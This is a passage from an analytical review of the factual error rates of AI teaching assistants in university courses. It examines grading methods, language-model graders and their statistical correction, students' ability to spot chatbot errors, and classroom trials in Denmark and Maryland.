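ChemTAsk did best on questions that called for ideas from several fields. When asked how to study the SOS response, an emergency system that helps bacteria survive antibiotics, it outlined an experiment using gene editing and fluorescence microscopy, while the human couldn't produce a reasonable answer in the time allowed. ChemTAsk also gave a better explanation of the "bump-and-hole" method, in which chemists reshape a protein and a small molecule so that they fit only each other.

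The human teaching assistants were more precise and tailored their answers to the class. On a question about sensors outside the cell, ChemTAsk retrieved an unhelpful document and explained something unrelated. On a question about particular fluorescent probes, the human knew more of the relevant detail. Both failures came at least partly from the material ChemTAsk had to work with, and a better search or a fuller set of documents might have fixed them.

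Unfortunately, a scale average can't be turned into an error rate. Suppose that all the grades for correctness were either 5 or 1, and let *x* be the share of 1s. An average of 4.7 then means

$$5(1-x)+1\cdot x=4.7\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad x=0.075$$

so 7.5% of the grades were the lowest possible. But if the graders gave only 4s and 5s, the same average means that they found no seriously wrong answers at all. The human average of 4.5 is compatible with anything from no bottom grades to 12.5%. The graders recorded the information needed for a human error rate, but the averages don't supply one.

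The human answerers were also at a disadvantage, because a teaching assistant in a real course can ask the student what they meant or look something up overnight. The five people who wrote the human answers are co-authors of the paper, which could have influenced them in either direction. Although the graders didn't know the source of each answer, GPT-4 Turbo's headings and bullet points made its answers easy to recognise. Graders agreed less about ChemTAsk's answers than about the human ones. Perez and colleagues suspect that tidy formatting impressed some graders, while others distrusted anything that looked like AI.

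While the course was running, the study's administrator read the exchanges and noticed no obvious factual errors, though some replies missed the question. But the staff who marked the coursework found that ChemTAsk's responses sometimes contained significant errors, which suggests that grading catches errors that reading along misses.

Perez, Shimogawa and Chang (2026) describe the system under a new name, TAsk. As in the ChemTAsk study, it beat expert teaching assistants on overall correctness, but the assistants were better at tailoring replies to the course. The course, nine-week duration and blinded comparison also match, so this is probably a fuller account of the same pilot and not a second test.

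### Deployments without an error rate

Dartmouth's *AI Can Deliver Personalized Learning at Scale, Study Shows* describes NeuroBot TA, an assistant for a neuroscience and neurology course at the university's medical school. Thomas Thesen, who teaches the course, and Soo Hwan Park, who once took it, followed 190 medical students in the fall 2023 and fall 2024 classes. Students used the assistant mainly to check facts, much more so before exams, and rarely for long discussions. Thesen and Park studied how students used the assistant and what they thought of it, but Dartmouth does not report that anyone graded the assistant's answers.

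Of the 143 students who completed the final survey on NeuroBot, more than a quarter mentioned trust and reliability, and nearly half found the assistant a useful study aid. The Dartmouth article that reports these figures also says students "overwhelmingly" trusted NeuroBot's curated knowledge more than general chatbots. The figures don't show overwhelming trust, though some students who didn't mention trust may have felt it. They also can't show whether the trust was deserved, because a student can be as satisfied with a confident wrong answer as with a confident right one.

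The largest single course is at Kobe University in Japan, where about 2,600 first-year students take an introduction to information literacy. *Implementing a Generative AI Chatbot Teaching Assistant in a Large-Scale On-Demand Course* (2026) describes an assistant used there that ran on GPT-4o. When students asked for the solution to an assignment or quiz, the researchers classified the replies only to measure how often the assistant gave a hint and how often it gave a direct answer. The classification does not measure how often either kind of reply was wrong.

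Two studies of smaller deployments also didn't grade the answers. Seshadri, Berrachid and colleagues (2026), in *Alan*, logged 2,217 questions to an assistant in a first-year programming course at the University of Toronto and asked students how helpful it was. Groher, Heissenberger and Vierhauser (2026), in *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor in an Introductory Programming*, logged 354 interactions in a Python course for business students in Linz, Austria, and three researchers independently sorted the questions into categories. Grading the answers would have taken about as much care, although graders would also have needed to know the right answers.

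In later work by the Budapest group, Szabó, Németh and Tátrai report in *Rethinking University Learning* that more than 2,000 students at thirteen Hungarian universities have used the system since autumn 2023. Instructors graded samples of the exchanges for factual accuracy, but the paper gives no error rate. This is unfortunate because the courses ranged from law to engineering and could have shown how much the rate depends on the subject.

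By late November 2025, a calculus instructor at EPFL had reviewed the chatbot's replies to 569 forum questions. The instructor deleted 44.7% of the replies, endorsed 26.3% unchanged, edited 1.4% and added a comment to 27.6%. These figures don't give an error rate. Barghorn and colleagues designed the review to protect students, not to count errors, and a comment could be anything from a correction to an extra insight.

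| Study | Model | Students | Answers graded, and by whom | What counted as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4 | 589 users | 600, by unnamed annotators | Erroneous content | 2.2% (7.7% with unhelpful replies) |
| *Integrating AI Tutors in a Programming Course* | Large language model | About half of 455 | Replies to questions within scope | Inaccurate reply | 2% of questions within scope |
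| Németh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 19 | 213, by one instructor | Clearly misleading or incorrect | 4.7% (14.6% with minor inaccuracies and repetitions) |
| Perez and colleagues (ChemTAsk) | GPT-4 Turbo | 19 | 50, by 14 graders, three per answer | | |
| Barghorn and colleagues | Fine-tuned small DeepSeek R1 | 154 | 569, by the course instructor | | |
| Szabó and colleagues | Commercial language model | Over 2,000 | Samples, by instructors | | |
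| Dartmouth (NeuroBot TA) | Large language model | 190 | | | |
| *Implementing a Generative AI Chatbot Teaching Assistant in a Large-Scale On-Demand Course* | GPT-4o | About 2,600 enrolled | | | |
| Seshadri and colleagues | GPT-4-class model | 251 registered | | | |
| Groher and colleagues | OpenAI model | 39 | | | |

Seven of the table's ten rows have no error rate. The other three rates use different definitions, and two of them are for GPT-4. None is for a model released in 2026. The time that grading takes probably explains the missing rates, as it did for the fixed tests.

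### Who and what the logs leave out

Even a carefully graded sample covers only logged answers. At Toronto, 453 students took the course, 251 registered for the assistant, and a little over 150 agreed to let the researchers log their questions, so the log leaves out about two thirds of the class. The students who signed up may have been keener, more confident with chatbots or more confused than the rest, and any of these differences would change what they asked.

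In 20.9% of the conversations that Liu and colleagues logged, users opened the assistant and asked nothing. Excluding the few that were developer tests, the share is still about 20%. The students may have only wanted the course documents that the page displays, or they may have been unable to put their problem into words. When an assistant is hard to question, some of the most difficult questions are never asked, which makes its error rate look lower.

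Students who give up are even harder to spot. About 31% of the conversations at Mines ended after a single exchange, and these look the same in the log whether the student got what they needed or read a useless reply and went to ask a friend. If bad answers drive students away, the people who stay are those whose questions the assistant handles well, and the error rate in the log can fall over a term even if the assistant doesn't improve.

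Among students who keep using a chatbot, a few ask a large share of the questions, so a random sample of answers largely reflects what those few wanted to know. In ChemTAsk's log, five of the 19 users account for 67.7% of the use. One person in Budapest asked 179 of the 825 questions. At Toronto, about ten students asked 50 or more each, or at least 500 of the 2,217.

It matters whether an audit averages over answers or over students. If student *i* asks $n_i$ questions and gets wrong answers to a share $e_i$ of them, and there are *S* students, the two averages are

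$$\text{per answer}=\frac{\sum_i n_i e_i}{\sum_i n_i}\qquad\qquad \text{per student}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_i e_i$$

Suppose, for illustration, that ChemTAsk's five heaviest users got wrong answers 2% of the time and the other 14 users 10% of the time. The error rate per answer would be 0.677 × 2% + 0.323 × 10%, or about 4.6%. The average student's error rate would be (5 × 2% + 14 × 10%)/19, or about 7.9%. An instructor deciding whether to recommend the assistant to a new class would want the average student's rate, but audits normally report the rate per answer.

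The gap could also be in the opposite direction. In the TAsk study, frequent users asked significantly fewer questions that called for analysis or evaluation than other students did, but simpler questions don't always get better answers. An auditor could check the direction by sampling the same number of answers from each student or by publishing the results by student. Both methods require knowing who asked each question. At Kobe, students chose their own pseudonymous login names, which protects their privacy but could make one person with several names look like several people. Even when identities are reliable, 213 answers to 19 students provide less information than 213 answers to 213 students, so the margin of error needs to account for repeated use.

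Liu and colleagues created a similar problem on a larger scale by drawing 200 conversations from each course, regardless of how busy it was. This is a sensible way to compare courses, but the pooled 2.17% gives a quiet course as much weight as a busy one. It matches the rate across all 12,060 conversations only if the courses had similar error rates or similar traffic.

Delays also make answers harder to grade. An instructor grading in June must know what a February deadline was when the student asked about it, and which documents the assistant could search that day. The Hungarian system stores the retrieved passages with each exchange, so a grader can check whether an answer was true, whether the passages supported it, and whether an error came from the search, the documents or the writing. If the log holds only questions and replies, graders can no longer check much of this by the end of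 term.

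## Whether instructors, automatic graders and students can tell that an answer is wrong

Every error rate so far depends on someone's judgement that an answer was wrong. At Michigan and in Budapest, a single instructor made that judgement in each case. A second instructor might have rejected the same number of answers but different ones.

### How often instructors agree

Suppose two instructors grade the same 100 answers and each rejects 20, but only 10 of the rejected answers are the same. They then agree on 80 answers, because they both reject 10 and both accept 70. That sounds good, but two people who each rejected 20% of answers at random would still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with this chance agreement, $p_e$:

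$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.80-0.68}{1-0.68}=0.375$$

Kappa is 1 when graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. In this example, each instructor would report an error rate of 20%. The rate would be 10% if an answer counted as wrong only when both instructors rejected it, and 30% if one rejection were enough.

Instructors can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is wrong. *Retrieval-Augmented Chatbots for Scalable Educational Support in Higher Education*, by Soliman, Kotte and colleagues, describes an assistant for student teachers in Germany that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The instructors wrote 60 questions, 20 each on the lectures, the seminar readings and the organisation of the course. Five instructors independently marked every reply right or wrong. Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among more than two graders, was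 0.37 for lecture questions, 0.47 for seminar questions and only 0.15 for organisational ones.

The 0.15 is low largely because the majority of the instructors rejected only 3 of the 20 organisational replies, and when nearly everything passes, chance agreement is already about 75%. This helps explain why the score is so low even though an exam date should be easier to grade than an essay topic. If individual instructors passed replies at about the same rate as the majority, any two of them agreed on roughly 80% of replies in each category. That still leaves a lot of disagreement, since two instructors differed on about as many replies as the majority judged to be wrong, one in five.

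A majority vote helps because individual graders' mistakes partly cancel out, but it takes a lot of time. Five people each grading the same 60 replies would need about 25 hours in total at five minutes per reply, the time EPFL's instructor needed.

### Letting a language model do the grading

A language model can grade thousands of replies in an afternoon. A support check like Jill Watson's compares each reply only with the retrieved passages. It needs no expert, so it can cover every answer in a live course, but it can't catch an out-of-date deadline if the passages give the same one.

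In a correctness check, the model gets the question, the reply and an expert's reference answer, and decides whether the reply matches the reference on the facts. This catches the old deadline if the reference answer is current. Someone has to write a reference answer for every question, so the check suits fixed question sets better than live logs.

Soliman and colleagues had GPT-4 check the same 60 replies for correctness, with a prompt that told it to ignore style and wording. GPT-4 accepted 49 replies and the majority of the instructors accepted 48. Similar totals can hide disagreements about individual replies, so kappa is more informative. Between GPT-4 and the instructor majority, it was 0.69 for lecture questions, 0.85 for seminar questions and 1.0 for organisational ones.

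The first two kappas are impossible with the published counts, which say that the majority accepted 16 lecture replies and 15 seminar replies. They fit almost exactly if those two counts have been swapped by mistake. In that case, GPT-4 and the majority disagreed on only three replies:

| | Majority of instructors: wrong | Majority of instructors: right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: wrong | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4: right | 2 | 47 |

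This is a good result for a 2023 model, but the test favored GPT-4. The people who did the human grading also wrote the questions and reference answers, so GPT-4 was working from their idea of a right answer.

GPT-4's agreement with individual instructors was much more variable, with kappas from 0.13 to 0.82. A model can seem more reliable than the experts partly because researchers compare it with the experts' combined view, which is steadier than any one person's. In *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* (Hu, Du and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V3 and two senior doctors scored 20 patient records written by medical students. The model agreed more closely with the doctors' average (0.893 on a measure of agreement for numerical scores) than the doctors did with each other (0.791). With only 20 records, that gap could easily be due to chance.

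The German study's best-known figure, a correct rate of 87%, comes from a later version of the assistant with a reranker, a program that reorders the retrieved passages by relevance. GPT-4 marked 52 of that version's 60 replies as correct, and no instructor graded them. The net gain of three correct replies over the earlier version came from organisational questions, where the score rose from 17 to 20 out of 20. Those questions drew on a single document of 20 passages, which may explain why this assistant handled practical questions better than Jill Watson did.

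### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader's sensitivity is the share of wrong answers it flags as wrong, and its specificity is the share of right answers it passes. If we treat the majority vote as the truth, GPT-4 had a sensitivity of 83% (10/12) and a specificity of 98% (47/48) in the German study. Since there were only 12 wrong answers, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 55% to 95%.

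The answers that a grader flags are a mixture of real errors and false alarms. If the true error rate is *e*, the flagged rate *f* is

$$f=e\cdot\text{sensitivity}+(1-e)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for *e* gives the correction:

$$e=\frac{f+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. The paper estimates the share of right answers instead of wrong ones, so it swaps the meanings of "sensitivity" and "specificity".

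Suppose that a grader flags 12% of an assistant's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true error rate is then

$$\frac{0.12+0.95-1}{0.80+0.95-1}=\frac{0.07}{0.75}\approx 9.3\%$$

In 1,000 answers, about 93 are wrong. The grader flags 75 of them and misses about 18. It also flags 45 of the 907 right answers, so more than a third of its 120 flags are false alarms.

The corrected rate is less certain than the number of graded answers suggests, because experts have to measure the sensitivity and specificity on a sample too. If they do so on $m_w$ wrong answers and $m_r$ right ones, and the model then grades *n* others, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

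$$\frac{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n}+e^2\,\dfrac{\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_w}+(1-e)^2\,\dfrac{\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{m_r}}{(\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1)^2}$$

Suppose the experts in the invented case checked the grader on 200 randomly chosen answers, of which 19 were wrong. The margin of error on the 9.3% estimate is then about 5.2 percentage points. If the experts had ignored the grader and counted the wrong answers in their own sample, the margin would have been about 4.0 points, so using the language model's 1,000 additional grades made the estimate less precise.

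A more accurate automatic grader would be worth using. Lee and colleagues tested seven recent models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. None was accurate enough to beat hand grading by this measure, though Claude Opus 4.6, one of the stronger models, came close. On an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough. Both benchmarks test which reply people prefer, so the results don't establish how well these models would grade facts about a course.

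### When the accuracies come from other material

The correction works only if the grader is as accurate on the new answers as it was on the ones experts checked. It still works if the error rate changes. Lee and colleagues show this mathematically, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirms it on nearly 10,000 pairs of chatbot replies. If students start asking harder questions, the grader will flag more answers and the formula will correctly give a higher rate.

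Estimates of the error rate can be wrong if errors are also harder to spot on the harder questions. Suppose an instructor measures an automatic grader's sensitivity as 0.80 and its specificity as 0.95 on textbook questions, then uses these figures to estimate the error rate on questions about deadlines and project rules. The grader flags 12% of answers again. If its sensitivity on the new questions is 0.50, the true error rate is 15.6%. If its sensitivity is unchanged but its specificity is 0.90, the true rate is 2.9%. The instructor would report 9.3% in both cases and couldn't tell from the flagged rate that the estimate was wrong.

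Changes of this size are realistic. The denominator of the correction, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called Youden's *J* and is a common measure of a grader's quality. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags right and wrong answers equally often. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, *J* averaged 0.41 for judging which chatbot reply people preferred and 0.05 for judging whether code was correct. Dividing by 0.05 multiplies any error in the numerator by 20.

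A grader's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade biology answers by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The grader's *J* was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw grades placed it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models widened that gap to 33 points. A university that checks its grader on one model's answers and later switches the assistant to another model risks the same kind of mistake.

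Researchers often have to accept this risk. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 for a program that decides whether two comments on a scientific paper are similar. These figures come from pairs that included an AI reviewer, but the study assumes that they also hold for pairs of human reviewers, which it calls plausible but untested. Checking more answers of the original kind wouldn't remove this assumption, because a larger sample only narrows the margin of error, as *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out.

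The formula is also useless for a grader that hardly flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model that checked the work of customer-transaction chatbots and caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect. On one data set it flagged nothing, so a dashboard would show no defects.

A safer method is to use the grader to select which answers the experts read. In the invented course, experts could grade all 120 flagged answers and find 75 wrong, then grade a random 200 of the 880 that passed and find 4 wrong. At that rate, about 18 of all the passed answers would be wrong, bringing the total to about 93 in 1,000, or 9.3% again. This estimate doesn't depend on a sensitivity or specificity measured elsewhere, so a bad grader can't bias it. Its margin of error is roughly 1.5 points, compared with about 2.6 if the experts had graded 320 of the 1,000 answers at random. Even a mediocre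 grader can save the experts some work this way.

### What learners notice

Students see every answer, so they could in principle catch more errors than any audit. The best evidence on whether they do is an experiment in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic the learner was studying. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could use the chatbot as much as they liked, along with an online textbook and search engines. Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and participants could earn a small bonus for using it.

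Learners had on average only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025), an account from Tiffany Li's university. Learners who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for those whose chatbot made none.

The study's design partly explains the drop in scores, because each planted error concerned exactly what the problems tested, whereas an ordinary error in a real course might never affect a grade. The groups were also not fully randomised. These limitations do not easily explain the low reporting rate, because the learners had a button for reporting errors, a reason to use it and the means to check. Some may have noticed an error and not bothered to report it, as also happens with feedback buttons in real courses.

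The chatbot's errors did more harm to learners who knew less about statistics. Many learners decided whether to check a reply by asking themselves if it conflicted with what they already knew, which doesn't work for someone who knows little or is mistaken. Learners who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found a similar pattern among people using a chatbot to look up information. When its answer was wrong, those who trusted chatbots more, or were more familiar with them, did worse.

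Students may struggle to spot a course assistant's errors because they tend to ask about what they don't understand. In *AI in the Classroom*, researchers watched medical students use ChatGPT during group work on clinical cases. The students used it most on topics they knew least about. It once wrongly stated that a drug's binding was reversible, and the students noticed only because a lecture had covered the correct mechanism.

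People whose task is to look for errors do better. In *VArsity* (2025), 30 power-engineering students had to find three real mistakes in a solution by ChatGPT o1, a reasoning model from late 2024. Eleven students found all three, five found two, seven found one and seven found none, an average of 56% of the mistakes. One student had solved the problem alone first, got the same wrong answer as ChatGPT, and didn't know what to do next. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, 639 participants caught on average 54% of the twelve errors planted in AI-assisted writing, such as invented citations and faulty logic.

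By contrast, the field study *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed conversations in which students used ChatGPT while answering quiz questions, and concluded that they did not over-rely on it. Students followed incorrect advice to a wrong answer in only 13 of about 315 attempts, but they ignored incorrect advice and got the answer right in only 9. The 13 may be low mainly because ChatGPT was seldom wrong on those questions.

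The chatbot's design can help a little. In Li, Song and colleagues' *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), shorter replies made it easier for learners to detect errors of logic, but didn't lead them to consult other sources more. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, fewer learners adopted its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. A warning on every reply doesn't help students identify which ones to doubt. Jill Watson's warning appears only when its support check fails, so the warning could be more useful if the check is accurate.

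### The 56% figure for medical students

Hu and colleagues write that medical students need training to evaluate AI output, and that "even with such training" they identified AI errors with only 56% accuracy, but the study they cite did not train anyone to evaluate AI. It therefore doesn't show whether training would help students check a course assistant.

That study is *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful* (Waldock, Lam and colleagues, 2025). In January 2024, during revision lectures at Imperial College London, the researchers showed final-year students ten multiple-choice exam questions with GPT-3.5's answers, five of which were wrong. They asked the students whether each answer was correct, what information they had used to decide, and which parts of their ordinary medical teaching had helped.

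For each of ten questions, Waldock and colleagues calculated the share of students who correctly judged whether GPT-3.5's answer was right or wrong. The median was 61%, and it fell to 56% after they excluded students who had given vague or inaccurate reasons for a correct judgement. Both figures include judgements of right answers, so the 56% isn't the share of errors that students identified.

The results for the individual questions look quite different when the right and wrong answers are separated:

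| GPT-3.5's answer | Students who judged it correctly, by question | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (5 questions) | 59%, 63%, 71%, 80%, 83% | 71% |
| Right (5 questions) | 47%, 56%, 57%, 59%, 64% | 57% |

The students were fairly good at catching wrong answers, and their main problem was rejecting right ones. They rejected about 71% of wrong answers (a sensitivity of 0.71) and accepted about 57% of right ones (a specificity of 0.57). At those rates, they would reject about 46% of the answers from an assistant that was wrong 10% of the time, and only about 15% of the rejected answers would be wrong.

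Students probably wouldn't be so suspicious in a real course, where nobody asks them to judge each answer and most answers are right. The share of students answering also fell during the session, from 98% on one question to 59% on another, so the later figures may come from the more confident students. The study shows that final-year students can often spot a wrong answer in their own field when asked to look for one, but it can't show whether training in evaluating AI would help.

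### What ratings, buttons and surveys are worth

A feedback button lets students grade answers, but their sensitivity is usually low. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong. If students report 15% of the wrong answers, as in the planted-error experiment, and 2% of the right ones because they misunderstood or disliked them, the instructor gets about 8 justified reports and 19 unjustified ones. If the error rate doubles to 10%, the total rises only from about 27 reports to 33. An instructor would have trouble distinguishing that increase from chance or from the effect of students being in a worse mood that week.

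The errors that students report are also a biased sample. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), experts checked 2,389 pieces of feedback that a language model gave to 70 students on a mock statistics exam. They found something wrong or confusing in 7% of the pieces, even though the model had been given the correct answers. Some of these errors were likely to create a misconception without the student noticing. Students would rarely report such errors, which do more harm than obvious nonsense.

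Satisfaction surveys measure correctness even less directly. *WIP* (2025) describes a GPT-4o tutor that gave feedback on circuit-analysis homework. Of 66 survey responses, 90.9% called the feedback helpful and one reported errors. Another student wrote that the tutor had marked their answer wrong although it matched the one shown as correct. The researchers categorized this response as "other", but attributed it to a hallucination as well. The two reports show that the tutor made mistakes, but they don't set an upper limit on how many.

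Surveys can also miss most of the class. For *Medical Students' Perceptions of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Large Language Models*, Athavale, Cresswell and Huffman (2026) encouraged 284 students at Bristol to use NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads. Nine took part in the study, two in an interview and seven in a survey. None of the seven rated the tool unreliable, but three of them had rarely or never used it. The researchers acknowledge these limits and did not measure accuracy. Students' expressed trust in Dartmouth's NeuroBot TA is similarly weak evidence, because nobody is known to have compared it with graded answers.

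Ratings show whether students find an assistant useful and want to keep using it. An instructor can check each complaint against the course materials, and even one confirmed complaint may reveal a missing announcement or an outdated syllabus that is causing many wrong answers. But a lack of complaints is very weak evidence that answers are correct, so an error rate has to include answers that nobody complained about.

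## Classroom trials and what they recorded

In a classroom trial, some students use an assistant, and researchers compare their results with those of students who had a teacher, another tool or no assistant. The researchers usually want to find out whether the assistant helps people learn. But a trial also has real students, a log of the answers and staff already collecting data, so it would be a convenient place to count wrong answers. In a crossover trial, where each participant uses both things being compared, researchers could even count a teacher's errors and a chatbot's errors for the same students. Researchers in Denmark ran a very small crossover trial in 2025.

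### A fictional drug company in Denmark

A master's course at the Technical University of Denmark teaches the quality rules for making medicines and food. It has three teachers and up to 120 students, and about 25% more students apply than it can take. In a mock audit, groups of students question a fictional company, ask to see its documents, and write a report on where it breaks the rules. A teacher used to play the company. Caccavale, Gargalo and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot, ChatGMP, to take over the role, and describe it in *Large Language Models in Teaching and Learning*.

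Unlike Jill Watson, ChatGMP searches by comparing a student's question with the questions in a database and retrieving the answer a teacher gave to the closest one. A language model, FLAN-T5 base, then turns that answer into a reply. The model can run on a laptop's graphics chip and was far weaker than the leading models even in 2024, when students first used ChatGMP.

Caccavale and colleagues chose a small model, FLAN-T5, because they expected it to stay close to the teacher's answer and so hallucinate less. They also compared it with the larger LLaMA 2 on ten questions, measuring how closely each reply resembled the teacher's answer. Cosine similarity was 0.68 for FLAN-T5 and 0.72 for LLaMA 2, while BLEU, a score for shared runs of words, was 0.39 for FLAN-T5 and 0.33 for LLaMA 2. The comparison didn't test whether FLAN-T5 hallucinated less, because both scores would hardly change if a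 model replaced "approved" with "rejected" in a long reply.

In spring 2024, three of the course's 21 groups chose to question the chatbot. In spring 2025, nine of 23 did. Afterwards, students could rate the quality of the answers from 1 to 5:

| Round | Students who responded | Teacher's answers | Chatbot's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024, groups chose | 14 for the teacher, 13 for the chatbot | 3.79 | 3.54 |
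| Spring 2025, groups chose | 13 for the teacher, 18 for the chatbot | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Fall 2025, crossover | 6 for both | 4.33 | 2.33 |

The gaps in the first two rounds are small enough to be due to chance, and they come from different people rating different conversations. Students who picked the chatbot mostly said they were curious or expected it to be less stressful, and three wanted to help the project so that more people could take the course. Volunteers like these may rate generously, and they had no teacher's answers to compare with the chatbot's.

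The groups that chose the chatbot got slightly lower grades. On the Danish scale, where 2 is a pass and 12 is the top mark, they averaged 6.8 in 2024, compared with 7.9 for the whole course, and 8.7 in 2025, compared with 9.1. The difference is weak evidence about the chatbot, because in 2025 the audit report was pass or fail and didn't count towards the grade, and the most ambitious students may have preferred a teacher. The researchers draw no conclusion from the difference.

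### Six students and two conversations with each auditee

In the crossover, six students in two groups of three audited both the teacher and the chatbot, spending 45 minutes on each. Four of them preferred the teacher, two thought both were good, and nobody preferred the chatbot.

The paper gives two different sets of scores for its main result, answer quality. Its table lists 4.33 for the teacher and 2.33 for the chatbot, but its text gives 4.50 and 3.17, which are the ratings for how happy students were with the experience. The table is right, because the published test statistic fits its figures.

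The published averages, standard deviations and test statistic fit only one set of whole-number ratings. The teacher got 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 and 3, and the chatbot got 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1. The paper doesn't show which ratings came from the same student, but the teacher's lowest rating equals the chatbot's highest, so no student can have rated the chatbot's answers above the teacher's.

Caccavale and colleagues report p = 0.008 for this difference. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which assumes independent groups, like the chi-square test at Michigan. The same six students rated both, so a paired test such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test would fit better. If the teacher and the chatbot were equally good, each student would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the probability that all six would favour the same one is

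$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6\approx 0.031$$

A two-sided exact paired test on six people can't give a p-value below 0.031, however bad the chatbot is. If the student who gave the teacher a 3 also gave the chatbot a 3, that student favours neither, and the p-value from the other five is 2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.063. The correct p-value is therefore 0.031 or 0.063, depending on how the scores pair up, which only the researchers know.

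Even this treats the six ratings as independent, but the three students in each group hear the same conversation, so if the chatbot misunderstands a question, it disappoints all three. If each group counts as one observation, there are only two observations, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.5.

The researchers don't say which audit came first, or whether they chose the order at random. A group that starts with the teacher learns what a full answer sounds like and which topics are worth pursuing, so it may judge the chatbot more harshly or question it more skilfully. With only two groups, a random order would have given little protection against this effect.

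The chatbot's rating fell from 3.67 to 2.33, perhaps partly because students could now compare it with a teacher. But these were also different students, who attended a more practical programme, worked half-time in companies and had already taken part in real audits. They weren't harsh about everything, since they rated the teacher slightly higher than the spring students had. They may have asked questions that only the teacher could handle. The teacher also found this group more challenging.

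### True answers to a different question

The students' comments are more informative than their ratings. One student in spring 2025 wrote that many answers were unrelated to the question. Others had to rephrase a question several times, and some got the same reply each time. The chatbot didn't recognise that a "program" and a "procedure" might be the same thing. It didn't retain earlier questions, so follow-ups failed unless the student repeated the context. It sometimes answered "Yes, of course" to a question it couldn't interpret. The crossover students also said that replies were generic and that many questions went unanswered.

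Caccavale and colleagues describe such replies as factually correct but unrelated to the question. Their system makes this failure likely because a database always has a closest match, even when nothing in it is close. If a student asks how the company checks its water supply and the nearest stored question is about air filters, a model that keeps to the retrieved text will repeat the teacher's answer about air filters. That reply would be true and supported by the database, but it would still be a wrong answer to the student's question.

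Nobody counted false statements or wrong answers in any of the three rounds, so the team can't know whether the small model did what they chose it for. They now doubt the choice, partly because students who were used to ChatGPT found the chatbot worse, and they planned to replace the model before spring 2026. A stronger model could notice that the retrieved answer doesn't fit and ask what the student means, but the researchers still worry that it could make up a fluent answer instead.

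Counting the chatbot's errors in this exercise would require telling mistakes from deliberate evasion. Teachers playing the company sometimes answer vaguely so that students learn to press for evidence. A student who gets an evasive reply from the chatbot can't tell whether the company is hiding something or the chatbot has misunderstood, and may report the chatbot's mistake as a violation by the company. The teachers could have graded the transcripts, because they know which documents exist and what faults they contain.

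### Lower grades at Maryland

The University of Maryland ran a much larger trial in fall 2025. According to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), the provost asked for the trial before offering the university's AI assistant to all 40,000 students. The provost also co-wrote the study of the trial. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and answered from materials that each instructor selected.

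Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, report on 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in subjects from English to biology. The team grouped instructors who taught the same course or similar ones, then randomly chose half of the 30 to add the assistant to their course websites. Choosing instructors instead of students is useful because classmates share answers, and a student without access could easily get them from a friend who had it.

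Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower in those with the assistant, and 0.37 lower when the team compared only sections of the same course. Estimated losses were more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to college as for other students. Homework scores showed no gain, and some estimates were negative.

Students with access also did less on the course website. In sections of the same course, page views fell by 0.37 standard deviations and active days by 0.51. Recorded participation, which includes quizzes, discussion posts and submitted assignments, fell by 0.90. Fewer page views could be harmless, since a student who asks the assistant for a deadline doesn't need to open the syllabus, but skipped quizzes and assignments would be more serious.

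These are very large effects, and there are good reasons to doubt them. The trial has thousands of students but only 30 instructors, and some instructors grade more generously than others. Suppose that a share *ρ* of the variation in grades lies between instructors and that each teaches *m* students. The standard error of the difference between two groups of 15 instructors, in standard deviations, is then roughly

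$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{15}\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)}$$

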